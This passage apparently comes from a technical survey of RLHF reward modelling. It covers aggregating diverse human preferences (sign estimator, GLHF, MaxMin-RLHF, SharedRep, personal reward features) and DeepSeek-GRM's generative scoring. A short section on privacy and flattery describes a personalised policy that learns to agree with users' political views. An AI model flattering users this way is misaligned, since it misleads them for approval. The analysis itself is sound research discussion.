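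Aouad and colleagues then assume that people's benefits are spread symmetrically around the average. For everyone who values a response 0.3 more than average, someone else values it 0.3 less. Then the majority in any comparison prefers the response with the higher average benefit. This is because two responses with the same average each get half the votes, and raising one response's average can only raise its share. Majority cycles are also impossible, since responses can always be ranked by their averages.

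The reward model therefore needs to predict only which response wins each comparison, not by how much. Write *Y* as 1 if the labeller picks *A* and −1 if they pick *B*. The sign estimator chooses the reward *r* that maximises the average of

$$Y \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

which is the same as agreeing with as many labels as possible. Developers can put this in place of the usual loss without tracking who gave which label. It doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, so they still have to set the KL penalty to suit.

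Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated people based on real survey respondents, without making their preferences symmetric. The learned reward disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for ordinary training. The angle between the learned weights and the true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, which is still a large error. In their guarantee, the error falls with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons.

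The sign estimator is least reliable for small groups with strong preferences, because they skew the distribution of preferences in the population. In the opening example, the first group's preference for *y* over *z* is 0.4 above the average and the second group's is 0.6 below it. If *y* gets most of the votes, the sign estimator will choose *y*.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups

A method with low distortion can still serve some groups badly, because distortion measures only the total loss. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how the loss arises between participants or groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash guarantee to many groups at once, using information a chatbot already has about its users, such as their custom instructions.

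Giving each group its own policy is difficult when groups overlap. If parents have one policy and people over 60 have another, it isn't clear which should serve a 65-year-old parent. Covering every combination of ten groups could take 1,024 policies, most trained on very little data.

Brodkey and colleagues' method, GLHF, keeps one lottery (a probability for each response) and one weight for each group:

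1. A user arrives, and the method mixes the lotteries of all the groups they belong to, according to the weights.
2. The user compares two responses. In the version that learns fastest, one comes from this mixture and the other is a random alternative.
3. The method shifts the lotteries of all the user's groups towards the winner. It also raises the weight of any group whose lottery seems to do better than the mixture.

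The final policy averages the mixtures from every round. With enough comparisons, no fixed lottery within the KL limit has much of an advantage over this policy in any listed group. The inequality behind the Nash guarantee then applies to each group separately, so each group's distortion, measured against the best fixed lottery for that group, is at most the optimal factor. If a group's members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, its distortion approaches 1. The error grows very slowly with the number of groups, but small groups need more data. Max-min training instead protects only the worst-off group.

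To test the method, Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They looked at the whole population and five groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They trained each learner on one simulated comparison per person and measured welfare with other people's ratings.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
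|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 |
| Picking a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised average welfare compared with picking at random, but lowered it for several groups. In this test people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. With β at 4, the results were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning. In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 types of reader and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning.

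The researchers used their judgement to pick the coffee groups after looking at some of the data, and they deliberately included groups with unusual tastes, so the advantage could be smaller for other groups. Four coffees are also far fewer than the replies a chatbot could write. Finally, a group that is not on the list gets no guarantee of its own.

### Asking each person more than once

Asking each person to make the same comparison twice can show whether a split comes from disagreement or indecision. If labellers split 73% to 27% because they all waver, only 61% of them will give the same answer the second time. If they split because each side firmly holds its view, all of them will give the same answer.

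Asking each person the same question twice doesn't always show which side feels more strongly. In the population where 20% want only *A* and 80% slightly prefer anything else, if each person compares *A* with a given rival twice, *A* wins both comparisons 31% of the time, and so does the rival. A third comparison breaks the tie, with *A* winning all three 24% of the time and the rival 19%.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain how many repeats a developer needs. If *p* is the chance that a particular person picks *A* over *B*, the difference in benefit to that person is

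$$u(A) - u(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here *p*ᵏ is the chance that *A* wins *k* times in a row, so asking each person *k* times gives the population average of the first *k* terms. The second term is always half the first, which is why a second comparison didn't break the tie. Later terms shrink quickly, so the number of repeats needed to rank options correctly grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit. No method can improve on that rate.

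Most people don't have to answer that many times. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods randomly varies the number of repeats, and averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task in one set of simulations. The assumption that each repeat is an independent choice is harder to satisfy, because someone who sees the same two replies three times may remember their earlier answer. Data from each person is scarce even without repeats. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models' replies, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

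Comparisons of different pairs can reveal more if people's preferences have a simple structure. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that everyone's weights, taken as a vector, have the same length. If the developer can ask about every combination of features, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average benefit. Two per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences.

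This doesn't contradict Gölz and colleagues' lower bound, because giving everyone's weights the same length rules out a population in which some people care ten times as much as others. Without such assumptions, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, developers can't identify the different types of labeller from pairwise comparisons and need rankings of three or more responses.

Developers can also ask people directly how strong their preferences are. Ge and colleagues show that asking once whether someone *strongly* prefers a response can replace two ordinary comparisons, if the developer can also control how different the two responses are. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 already recorded when one response was "significantly better". *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) recovers the average preference of an anonymous group by using how long people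 take to choose, since quick decisions tend to reflect strong preferences.

### Whether to maximise the average

All these methods must compare benefits between people. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same β, which treats consistent choices as a sign of strong feelings. But a dogmatic person may choose consistently between two replies that hardly affect them, and a careless person may click at random when the choice matters to them. Collecting more comparisons can't correct this, because choices depend only on β multiplied by the benefit.

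Even perfectly measured averages can hide inequality. In the opening example, *z* has six times the average benefit of *y* but gives 60% of users nothing. Ge and colleagues consider a measure that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. With a multiple of 1, *y* scores 0.01 and *z* scores −0.08, so *y* ranks higher. But a reply that gives everybody nothing would score 0 and also rank above *z*, although *z* leaves no one worse off than that reply would and makes 40% of users much better off.

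Another option is Nash welfare (unrelated to Nash learning except in name), which is the average of the logarithm of each person's benefit. A gain therefore counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Nash welfare requires every benefit to be above zero. If everyone gets an extra 0.1 from either reply, it favours *z*, which scores −1.38 against −1.89 for the other reply. Both measures depend on how benefits are spread, and Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person isn't enough to determine the standard deviation. For example, if half the population wants exactly the opposite of the other half, every vote is a tie, however much or little the outcome matters to them.

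Gölz and colleagues call high average welfare necessary but not sufficient. But it is debatable whether it is even necessary when a slightly lower average would prevent severe harm to a few people. If benefits range from 0 to 1, a reply that lowers one person's benefit from 1 to 0 and raises 99 others' by 0.02 each increases the average, but few people would accept that trade if the one person has been poisoned.

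## Separate rewards for groups and individuals

In the earlier example where 60% of users slightly preferred reply *y* and 40% strongly preferred *z*, the best single reply gave an average benefit of 0.36. If each user got the reply they preferred, the average would rise to 0.42 and nobody would be worse off. A chatbot can often do this because it writes a separate reply to each person. But the developer then needs a reward for each group or person, and has much less data for each one.

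### How much people differ

How much separate rewards could help depends on how often people want different replies. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each person filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held about six conversations with language models drawn from a set of 21. The team asked for two conversations about the person's values, two about something controversial and two about anything. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

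No model was most people's favourite. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three other randomly chosen models, compared with 25% by chance. Rankings also depended on who was rating. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa.

Kirk and colleagues also drew random samples of 100 Americans and let each sample pick one model for everyone. All-white samples tended to pick models that the whole population liked more, but non-white participants liked less, than the models that representative samples picked. Asking people what they want may not help much either, because their survey answers about what mattered correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices.

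PRISM can't fully separate differences in taste from chance, because only one person rated each set of answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed many people the same replies. They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions from research on global values: traditional versus secular values, and security versus self-expression. People chose between a reply from each end of the dimension, a balanced reply and a Llama model's default reply.

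In every country, the average person was near the middle, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Each person made only about 14 choices across the two dimensions, so some of this spread must be due to chance. English replies from 21 language models were much more alike. Nearly all expressed secular and self-expression values, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

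This similarity limits what we can learn from any preference dataset. Suppose someone writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but if all the candidate replies are secular, the labels can't show who wants which. When a model wrote four replies independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four replies together that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

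Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models towards each of the four values, using GPT-4o to label the replies. With ordinary candidate replies, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about as often as expected by chance, but with the more varied replies they won about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

The team used varied replies to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of its prompts. The median person made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, so it is easier to learn what each person wants.

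### MaxMin-RLHF: raising the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give each group its own reward model. They first prove that a single model can't fit groups with different preferences. Suppose 80% of labellers pick *A* over *B* 90% of the time, and the other 20% pick *A* only 10% of the time. The pooled share for *A* is 74%, which is 16 points too low for the majority and 64 points too high for the minority. Each group's error is the 80-point gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the labels.

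The proof turns this into a lower limit on the error in the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the distance between the pooled weights and group *u*'s true weights is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

where η*ᵤ* is the group's share of the labels and *D* limits the size of the features. With two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities. With more groups, it measures how much further *u* is from some other group than the remaining groups are. The error carries over to the policy, so small groups with unusual preferences lose most.

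Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it compares the shared policy with a policy made for a single group. If groups want different things, no shared policy can serve every group as well as a policy made for that group alone, however many reward models the developer trains.

The method doesn't need to know anyone's age or nationality, only which labels came from the same person. It sorts people with expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for finding hidden groups:

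1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. For each person, the algorithm calculates how likely each reward model makes that person's choices, and assigns the person to the best one.
3. It retrains each reward model on the comparisons made by the people assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

Suppose someone has made three comparisons. One reward model gave their choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.34. Another gave them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.14. The person joins the first model's group because its product is higher.

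Policy training then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}\big).$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. Suppose response *A* has a reward of 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, *B* has the reverse, and a compromise *C* has 0.6 for both. Without a KL penalty, the policy will always write *C*. If *C* has a reward of only 0.3, the policy will instead write *A* half the time and *B* the other half, which gives both groups an average of 0.5.

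But comparing groups in this way needs a common scale, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. Adding 2 to all of the minority's rewards could make the majority the worst-off group. The developer has to fix the zero point, for example by restricting the form of the reward or measuring each group's gain over the starting model.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin on film reviews written by GPT-2. In the training data, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while training with MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences were easy to reconcile because one review can satisfy both.

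They then used a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, and had GPT-4 simulate users from three pairs of groups with different preferences. The algorithm sorted every user into the correct group by its fourth round. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

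The table shows how often each trained model beat the original Tulu 2, according to GPT-4. Each cell gives the first group's result and then the second's.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| One reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

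MaxMin seems to have learned its rewards from groups of equal size, so the second row is the fairer comparison. In that row, MaxMin led by between 2 and 8 points for the second group, on a test of only 50 prompts. The bigger gap in the last row reflects the benefits of both the method and balanced data.

### When the worst-off group is small

MaxMin should help small groups most, but their reward models also have the least data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. The error in a separately trained reward model is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data from its group, so a group with 1% of the labels has about ten times the error it would have with all of them.

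SharedRep-RLHF learns part of the reward from everyone. The ordinary approach fits a weight for each of the language model's internal features, and the small GPT-2 has 768 of them. SharedRep-RLHF first uses everyone's comparisons to combine these features into a few shared traits, then learns how much each group values each trait. With two traits and weights that sum to one, it has to learn only one number for each group.

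Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the mathematics test, the majority mainly wanted short answers, while the minority mainly wanted answers with guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
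|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, MaxMin did better than sharing once the minority had 15% of the data, perhaps because the shared traits left out something that a separate reward model could learn from that much data. Both methods still did much worse than training on the true rewards.

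Mukherjee and colleagues also derive an upper bound on SharedRep's error that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, regardless of how large each group is. This seems too optimistic, because only a group's own comparisons can show how much it values each trait. Without any labels from a group, SharedRep would have no basis for setting that group's weights.

Some datasets don't record who gave which label. *PrefMoE*, by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), tries to handle disagreement in simulated robot tasks without this information. Its reward model has four "experts", each of which scores a stretch of robot behaviour, and a small network that sets the weight of each expert's score for that stretch. With labels from 100 people, policies trained on this reward averaged 84.3 on walking and running tasks, compared with 77.4 for the same design with one expert. With labels from only ten people, the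 two designs performed almost the same.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the experts learn the criteria of different labellers. But the experts' weights depend on the behaviour, not the person, so the model gives the same behaviour the same score even when two people disagree about it. The extra experts may instead help the model cope with contradictory labels. When they flipped another 30% of the labels at random, the four-expert version kept 88% of its performance, compared with 74% for the single-expert version.

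### How much data a personal reward needs

Data is even scarcer for individuals than for groups. Suppose people on average don't care whether a reply is formal, but one person gives formality a reward of 0.5, and so picks the more formal reply 62% of the time. A pooled reward of 0 has a squared error of 0.25 for this person, and more pooled data doesn't reduce this error because it comes from bias. An estimate from the person's own choices avoids this bias, at least with enough data, but its variance is roughly 4.3 divided by the number of comparisons. It therefore becomes more accurate than the pooled reward after about 17 comparisons. If the person's reward for formality were only 0.1, it would take about 400.

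Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse this trade-off between bias and variance. One of their methods sorts people into clusters and trains a reward for each. More clusters mean less bias, because the people in each are more alike, but more variance, because each has less data. Another method gives everyone a personal reward built from shared features. With *N* people who each make *n* comparisons, and *k* shared features, the uncertainty about each person's reward is roughly

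$$\frac{k\,C}{N n} + \frac{k + \log N}{n},$$

leaving out constants and a small correction. Here *C* measures how complicated the shared features are. The left-hand term is the cost of learning the features, and it shrinks as more people join. The right-hand term is the cost of learning one person's weights, and other people's data can't reduce it. Sharing features therefore lets a developer learn complicated features from the crowd and leaves only *k* numbers for each person to supply.

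The theory also requires that the labellers' preferences together cover all the shared features. If nobody in the training data cares about religious comfort, the model may not learn a feature for it, and adjusting the weights for a newcomer who does care can't make up for this.

Personal rewards also give people less reason to lie than shared ones, because someone who exaggerates a preference mostly makes their own replies worse. For shared rewards, Park and colleagues propose charging labellers an amount that depends on what they report, designed so that honesty is their best strategy.

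### Reward features

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, developed a practical version at Google DeepMind. The reward for person *h* is

$$r_h(x,y) = w_{h,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{h,d}\,\phi_d(x,y),$$

where the features φ are the same for everyone and the weights *w* belong to the person. Training learns the features and the labellers' weights together, using the Bradley-Terry model on comparisons marked with an anonymous ID. Nobody has to name the features or explain their choices.

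When a new person arrives, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting. This is logistic regression, a standard method with a single best answer that a computer can find quickly. Suppose there are two features, which happen to measure detail and humour, and a newcomer makes 30 comparisons:

| How the replies differ | Newcomer picks the reply with more | Fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
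| One has 1 more unit of detail | 8 times out of 10 | 79% |
| One has 1 more unit of humour | 3 times out of 10 | 29% |
| One has 1 more unit of both | 6 times out of 10 | 61% |

The best-fitting weights are 1.33 for detail and −0.89 for humour. The model can now predict choices of a kind the newcomer has never made. If one reply has an extra unit of detail and the other an extra unit of humour, the reward gap is 2.22, so the newcomer should pick the detailed one 90% of the time.

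Barreto and colleagues also ask whether a developer should collect more labels from each person or recruit more people. Take *m* raters who each label *n* examples, and scale the loss so that it runs from 0 to 1. For any one model chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between its average loss on this data and its true average loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

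*V*within is how much the loss varies between examples for a typical person, and *V*between is how much the average loss varies between people. Adding examples per person reduces only the part of the bound that comes from *V*within, while adding people reduces the whole bound, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number.

For example, if *V*within is 0.04, *V*between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the limit is 0.047 with 100 raters labelling ten examples each. Unlimited examples from the same 100 raters would lower it only to 0.042. Using 1,000 raters who label one example each would lower it to 0.020, with the total still at 1,000 labels.

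A developer who wants personal rewards needs many raters to learn the features, and several comparisons from each rater to learn how much that person values each feature. Taken literally, the bound implies asking each person only once, but it covers how well the training data represent the population, and one comparison gives very little information about a person's own weights.

For the main experiments, the team simulated many people so that it would know their preferences exactly. It defined 13 measurable features of a reply, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated person liked or disliked each feature, which allows 8,192 different combinations of preferences. The reward models were not given these features and learned their own from about 61,000 comparisons. The team then tested the models on 500 new simulated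 people.

With ten comparisons from each new person, the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of their other choices. Its advantage over an ordinary reward model grew as people's preferences became more varied. With 32 or more learned features, its accuracy hardly dropped even when people were as different as possible. Using more than 30 comparisons per person helped only slightly. When the team used each model to pick the best of up to 40 replies, the simulated people more often preferred the reward-feature model's pick, and the margin grew with the number of replies.

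Refitting only the last layer of the ordinary reward model to each new person gave almost no improvement. If half the labellers like long replies and half dislike them, their labels cancel out, so training on the pooled labels does little to teach the model to measure length. Training has to account for who gave each label while the model is learning its features.

Barreto and colleagues also tried in-context personalisation, which puts a person's ten comparisons in a language model's prompt and asks it to predict the next choice. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance. Both models are old now, and someone who likes adverbs but dislikes synonyms also isn't much like the people in their training data. They might do better with real users, whose tastes tend to be correlated in familiar ways.

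In a more realistic test, existing reward models stood in for users. The team left out examples on which nearly all the stand-ins agreed, then fitted the reward-feature model to each stand-in in turn with 50 comparisons. It matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases. But each stand-in was an average over many people, so the method still needs to be tested on individuals.

### Adapting without refitting

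*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to infer a new person's reward from examples in its input. The model doesn't need to be refitted when a new person arrives or changes their mind, but it has difficulty with people unlike anyone in the training data.

The paper proves this for a simplified one-layer transformer. The network multiplies each of the newcomer's choices by the difference in features between the two replies, averages the results, and uses a fixed linear rule to turn the average into weights. If there is one feature and the replies always differ by one unit, someone with a weight of 1 has an average of 0.46, and someone with a weight of 4 has an average of 0.96. A rule that is right for the first person multiplies the average by 2.16, so it gives the second person a weight of only 2.1. It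 then predicts that the second person will pick their preferred reply 89% of the time, when the true rate is 98%.

The proof shows only that this simple network can't adapt from choices alone, though the paper describes such adaptation as fundamentally impossible, even for expressive transformers. The choices do contain the necessary information, since the logistic regression that Barreto and colleagues use would recover both people's weights exactly from unlimited comparisons that vary enough.

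The proposed remedy is to also record how long people take to choose. In a standard model of decision-making, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Under this model, the average choice (counted as 1 or −1) divided by the average response time equals twice the reward gap, so a linear rule can work for everyone.

In simulations, using response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on an unfamiliar type of person from 69% to 88%, though its accuracy on familiar types fell from 93% to 91%. In data from 42 people choosing between snacks, accuracy on unfamiliar people rose from 63% to 71% with 16 examples. Using response times for chatbot replies would be harder, because the time someone takes to compare two long answers depends on how fast they read as well as how strongly they prefer one. The theory also averages response times over several people with the same preferences, and a developer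 would have to find those people first.

### Privacy, flattery and replies that affect others

Thirty comparisons is a lot to ask of someone who only wants help with an email, and it is more than ten times the number Chatbot Arena's users made on average. A company could learn people's preferences from ordinary conversations instead, but these can be very personal, and Kirk and colleagues warn of privacy risks even in a dataset without names. A set of weights that predicts which replies about religion or abortion someone likes may reveal their beliefs even if the company deletes the conversations.

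A personal reward can also give people what they like at the expense of what is good for them. If a user keeps choosing replies that support their political views, the fitted weights will favour agreement, and a policy trained on that reward will agree with them more. In a pooled reward, the preferences of people on opposite sides partly cancel out. Pooling does not protect against flattery in general, though, because almost everyone may like praise.

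Kirk and colleagues give the example of people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. They question whether all preferences should count as legitimate feedback. The experiments above don't show how serious this problem is, because they measured how well a reward predicted or satisfied preferences, not what happened to people whose preferences were satisfied for months.

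One partial solution is to personalise only some of the reward. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add features for agreed measures such as safety and factual accuracy. Developers could give these features the same weight for everyone and let people choose their own weights for tone, length and humour. But in a weighted sum, a strong enough preference for detail could still outweigh safety, so developers would also need a safety threshold like Llama 2's. They would also have to decide which features are matters of taste, which is hard for questions such as how to discipline a child.

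Some replies have to be the same for everyone, or at least follow the same rules. A public health notice can't have a different version for each reader. Instructions for setting off a pyrotechnic charge affect people who never see the conversation, so the developer shouldn't use the user's own reward to decide whether the chatbot should provide the instructions. In these cases, the developer can learn separate rewards to find out who disagrees, but someone still has to combine those rewards.

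MaxMin's way of combining separate rewards can be extreme. Suppose one notice is worth 0.9 to 99% of readers and 0.30 to the rest, and another is worth 0.31 to everybody. MaxMin picks the second, which is much worse for almost everyone and only slightly better for a few. The groupwise distortion guarantees described earlier are less drastic, because they protect every listed group. Kirk and colleagues add that people who discuss a question together may reach a different conclusion than a developer would get by asking each of them separately, so even perfect personal rewards might not show what they would agree to share.

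## DeepSeek-GRM: a scorer that writes its own criteria

Even a reward model fitted to one person has to score every kind of task they bring, from poems to tax questions. Most of the reward models described so far are scalar, meaning they read a prompt and a response and output only a number. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, argue that scalar models generalise poorly across domains. Their alternative is DeepSeek-GRM, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025. It is a generative reward model that writes criteria for each prompt before scoring the responses.

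### Why a bare number transfers poorly

A scalar reward model outputs a score without the criteria behind it. Training strengthens whatever features of a response predict the labels, so the score can depend heavily on an easy feature such as length. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) saw this when they trained reward models on votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. Such a model will do well in domains where people prefer thorough replies and badly in domains where they don't.

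Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model and DeepSeek-GRM from the same 27-billion-parameter language model, Gemma 2, using as much of the same data as possible. They tested both on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. The scalar model picked the better response in 83% of the helpfulness pairs but only 51% of the harmlessness pairs, which is about chance. DeepSeek-GRM scored 81% on helpfulness and 76% on harmlessness. Scalar models can avoid this failure when trained on plenty of red-teaming data, as Bai and colleagues' pooled reward models did.

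### From principles to a score

DeepSeek-GRM's instructions list four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. The model then adds its own criteria, which Liu and colleagues call principles.

Suppose someone asks for an explanation of compound interest for a ten-year-old, in under 80 words, with a sum the child can check. Reply *A* is plain and correct: £100 growing by 10% a year becomes £110 and then £121. Reply *B* is a lively story about a snowball, but it says that the £100 becomes £120 after two years. An invented judgement might go like this:

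1. Principles: the sum is right (40%), a ten-year-old could follow the explanation (30%), it is under 80 words (20%), and the child can check the sum (10%).
2. Critique: *A* gets both years right but is a little dry. *B* is more fun to read, but it leaves out the interest on the first year's interest, which is the point of the explanation.
3. Scores: 8 out of 10 for *A* and 5 out of 10 for *B*.

For a coding request, the principles might instead cover whether the program handles empty input. The weights are only text, and no step uses them to calculate the final scores, so those scores needn't equal a weighted sum. The model also reads all the replies together, so *A*'s score can depend on the other replies, although switching from pairs to longer lists changed accuracy on RMB by no more than half a point.

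Writing principles doesn't help if the principles are bad. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4o judged difficult chat prompts with 76.1% accuracy without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. When the team kept only principles that had led to correct scores, accuracy rose to 77.8%. For the untrained Gemma model, it rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. This selection used the correct answers, which a reward model won't have in practice, so the team trained DeepSeek-GRM to write better principles.

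### Training the scorer

The first stage, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the model the format. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each set of responses three times. The team discarded every judgement that failed to give the best response the highest score. They also discarded, as too easy, prompts that the model judged correctly all three times. To get usable judgements on hard prompts, they sometimes told the model which response was best, but these critiques could skip the reasoning. The team fine-tuned Gemma on about 186,000 of the remaining judgements and more than a million ordinary instruction examples.

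The second stage trains DeepSeek-GRM with reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. For each example, the model writes four judgements of the same responses. A judgement gets a reward of 1 if it gives the best response the highest score, and −1 if it doesn't. Training makes judgements with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If three of the four are right, each of those gets a push upwards, and the fourth gets a push downwards that is three times as strong. If all four are right or all four are wrong, their rewards are equal, so they don't favour any of the judgements.

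The scorer therefore learns from a verifiable reward, which comes from automatically comparing its scores with a label. The comparison doesn't cover the principles or the critique, so a judgement that reaches the right answer for a bad reason gets full reward. Each label also records one best response, so training favours principles that lead to the same choice as the labeller's.

Having the model write its own principles raised its average accuracy across benchmarks by 2.4 points. Training in one domain also helped somewhat in others. When the team left the mathematics comparisons out of training, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 70.4% on difficult chat prompts and from 88.0% to 85.3% on safety.

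### Sampling, voting and filtering

Unlike a scalar reward model, which gives a response the same score every time, DeepSeek-GRM can write different principles each time, so one judgement may cover something that another leaves out. Liu and colleagues sample several judgements, shuffling the order of the responses, and add up the scores. This also gives a finer scale, since the total from 32 judgements can range from 32 to 320, while a single score ranges from 1 to 10.

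A second model then filters the judgements. This "meta" reward model is itself scalar. It reads each judgement and predicts whether it is correct, and only the half with the best predictions count. For the compound interest prompt, four judgements might look like this:

| Judgement | Main principle | *A* | *B* | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sum is right | 8 | 5 | Keep |
| 2 | The story is lively | 6 | 9 | Drop |
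| 3 | The sum is right | 9 | 6 | Keep |
| 4 | A child could follow it | 7 | 9 | Drop |

Without the filter, *A* wins by only 30 to 29, because two judgements missed the mistake in *B*. With the filter, *A* wins by 17 to 11.

Adding scores is a voting rule that, unlike Borda count, reflects how strongly each judgement favours a response. But all the votes come from one model, so if its training data left out what some group of people cares about, sampling it 32 times may not help.

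Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE, one based on human votes and the other on questions with known answers. DeepSeek-GRM scored 67.9% with one sampled judgement, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. With the filter, it scored 72.0% with eight judgements and 72.8% with 32. GPT-4o scored 71.3%, and a scalar model with 340 billion parameters scored 70.5%.

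Much of the gain from plain voting only offsets the randomness of sampling. DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.9% when it wrote a single judgement by always choosing the most likely next word. Voting over 32 sampled judgements scored 1.1 points higher, and the filter added another 1.8.

Liu and colleagues also argue that sampling more judgements from a model can work better than training a larger one. Their 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% on RewardBench with 32 votes, and a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4% with a single judgement. But the larger version had less fine-tuning data and no reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

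### Where DeepSeek-GRM trailed

The overall averages hide large differences between domains. All the tests below compare two responses, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Test | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (RMB) | 83.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 51.0% | 76.1% | 77.4% |
| Human votes (PPE) | 68.3% | 64.7% | 67.2% |
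| Mathematics (PPE) | 73.2% | 68.8% | 70.0% |
| Precise instructions (PPE) | 66.0% | 59.8% | 70.4% |
| Code (PPE) | 68.8% | 50.1% | 50.8% |

DeepSeek-GRM was no better than guessing on code, even with 32 judgements and the filter. When the team gave it a correct answer, its average accuracy on the PPE questions with known answers rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. So it seems to have had more trouble working out the answers than comparing responses with them. Checking answers automatically would avoid this problem for many such tasks.

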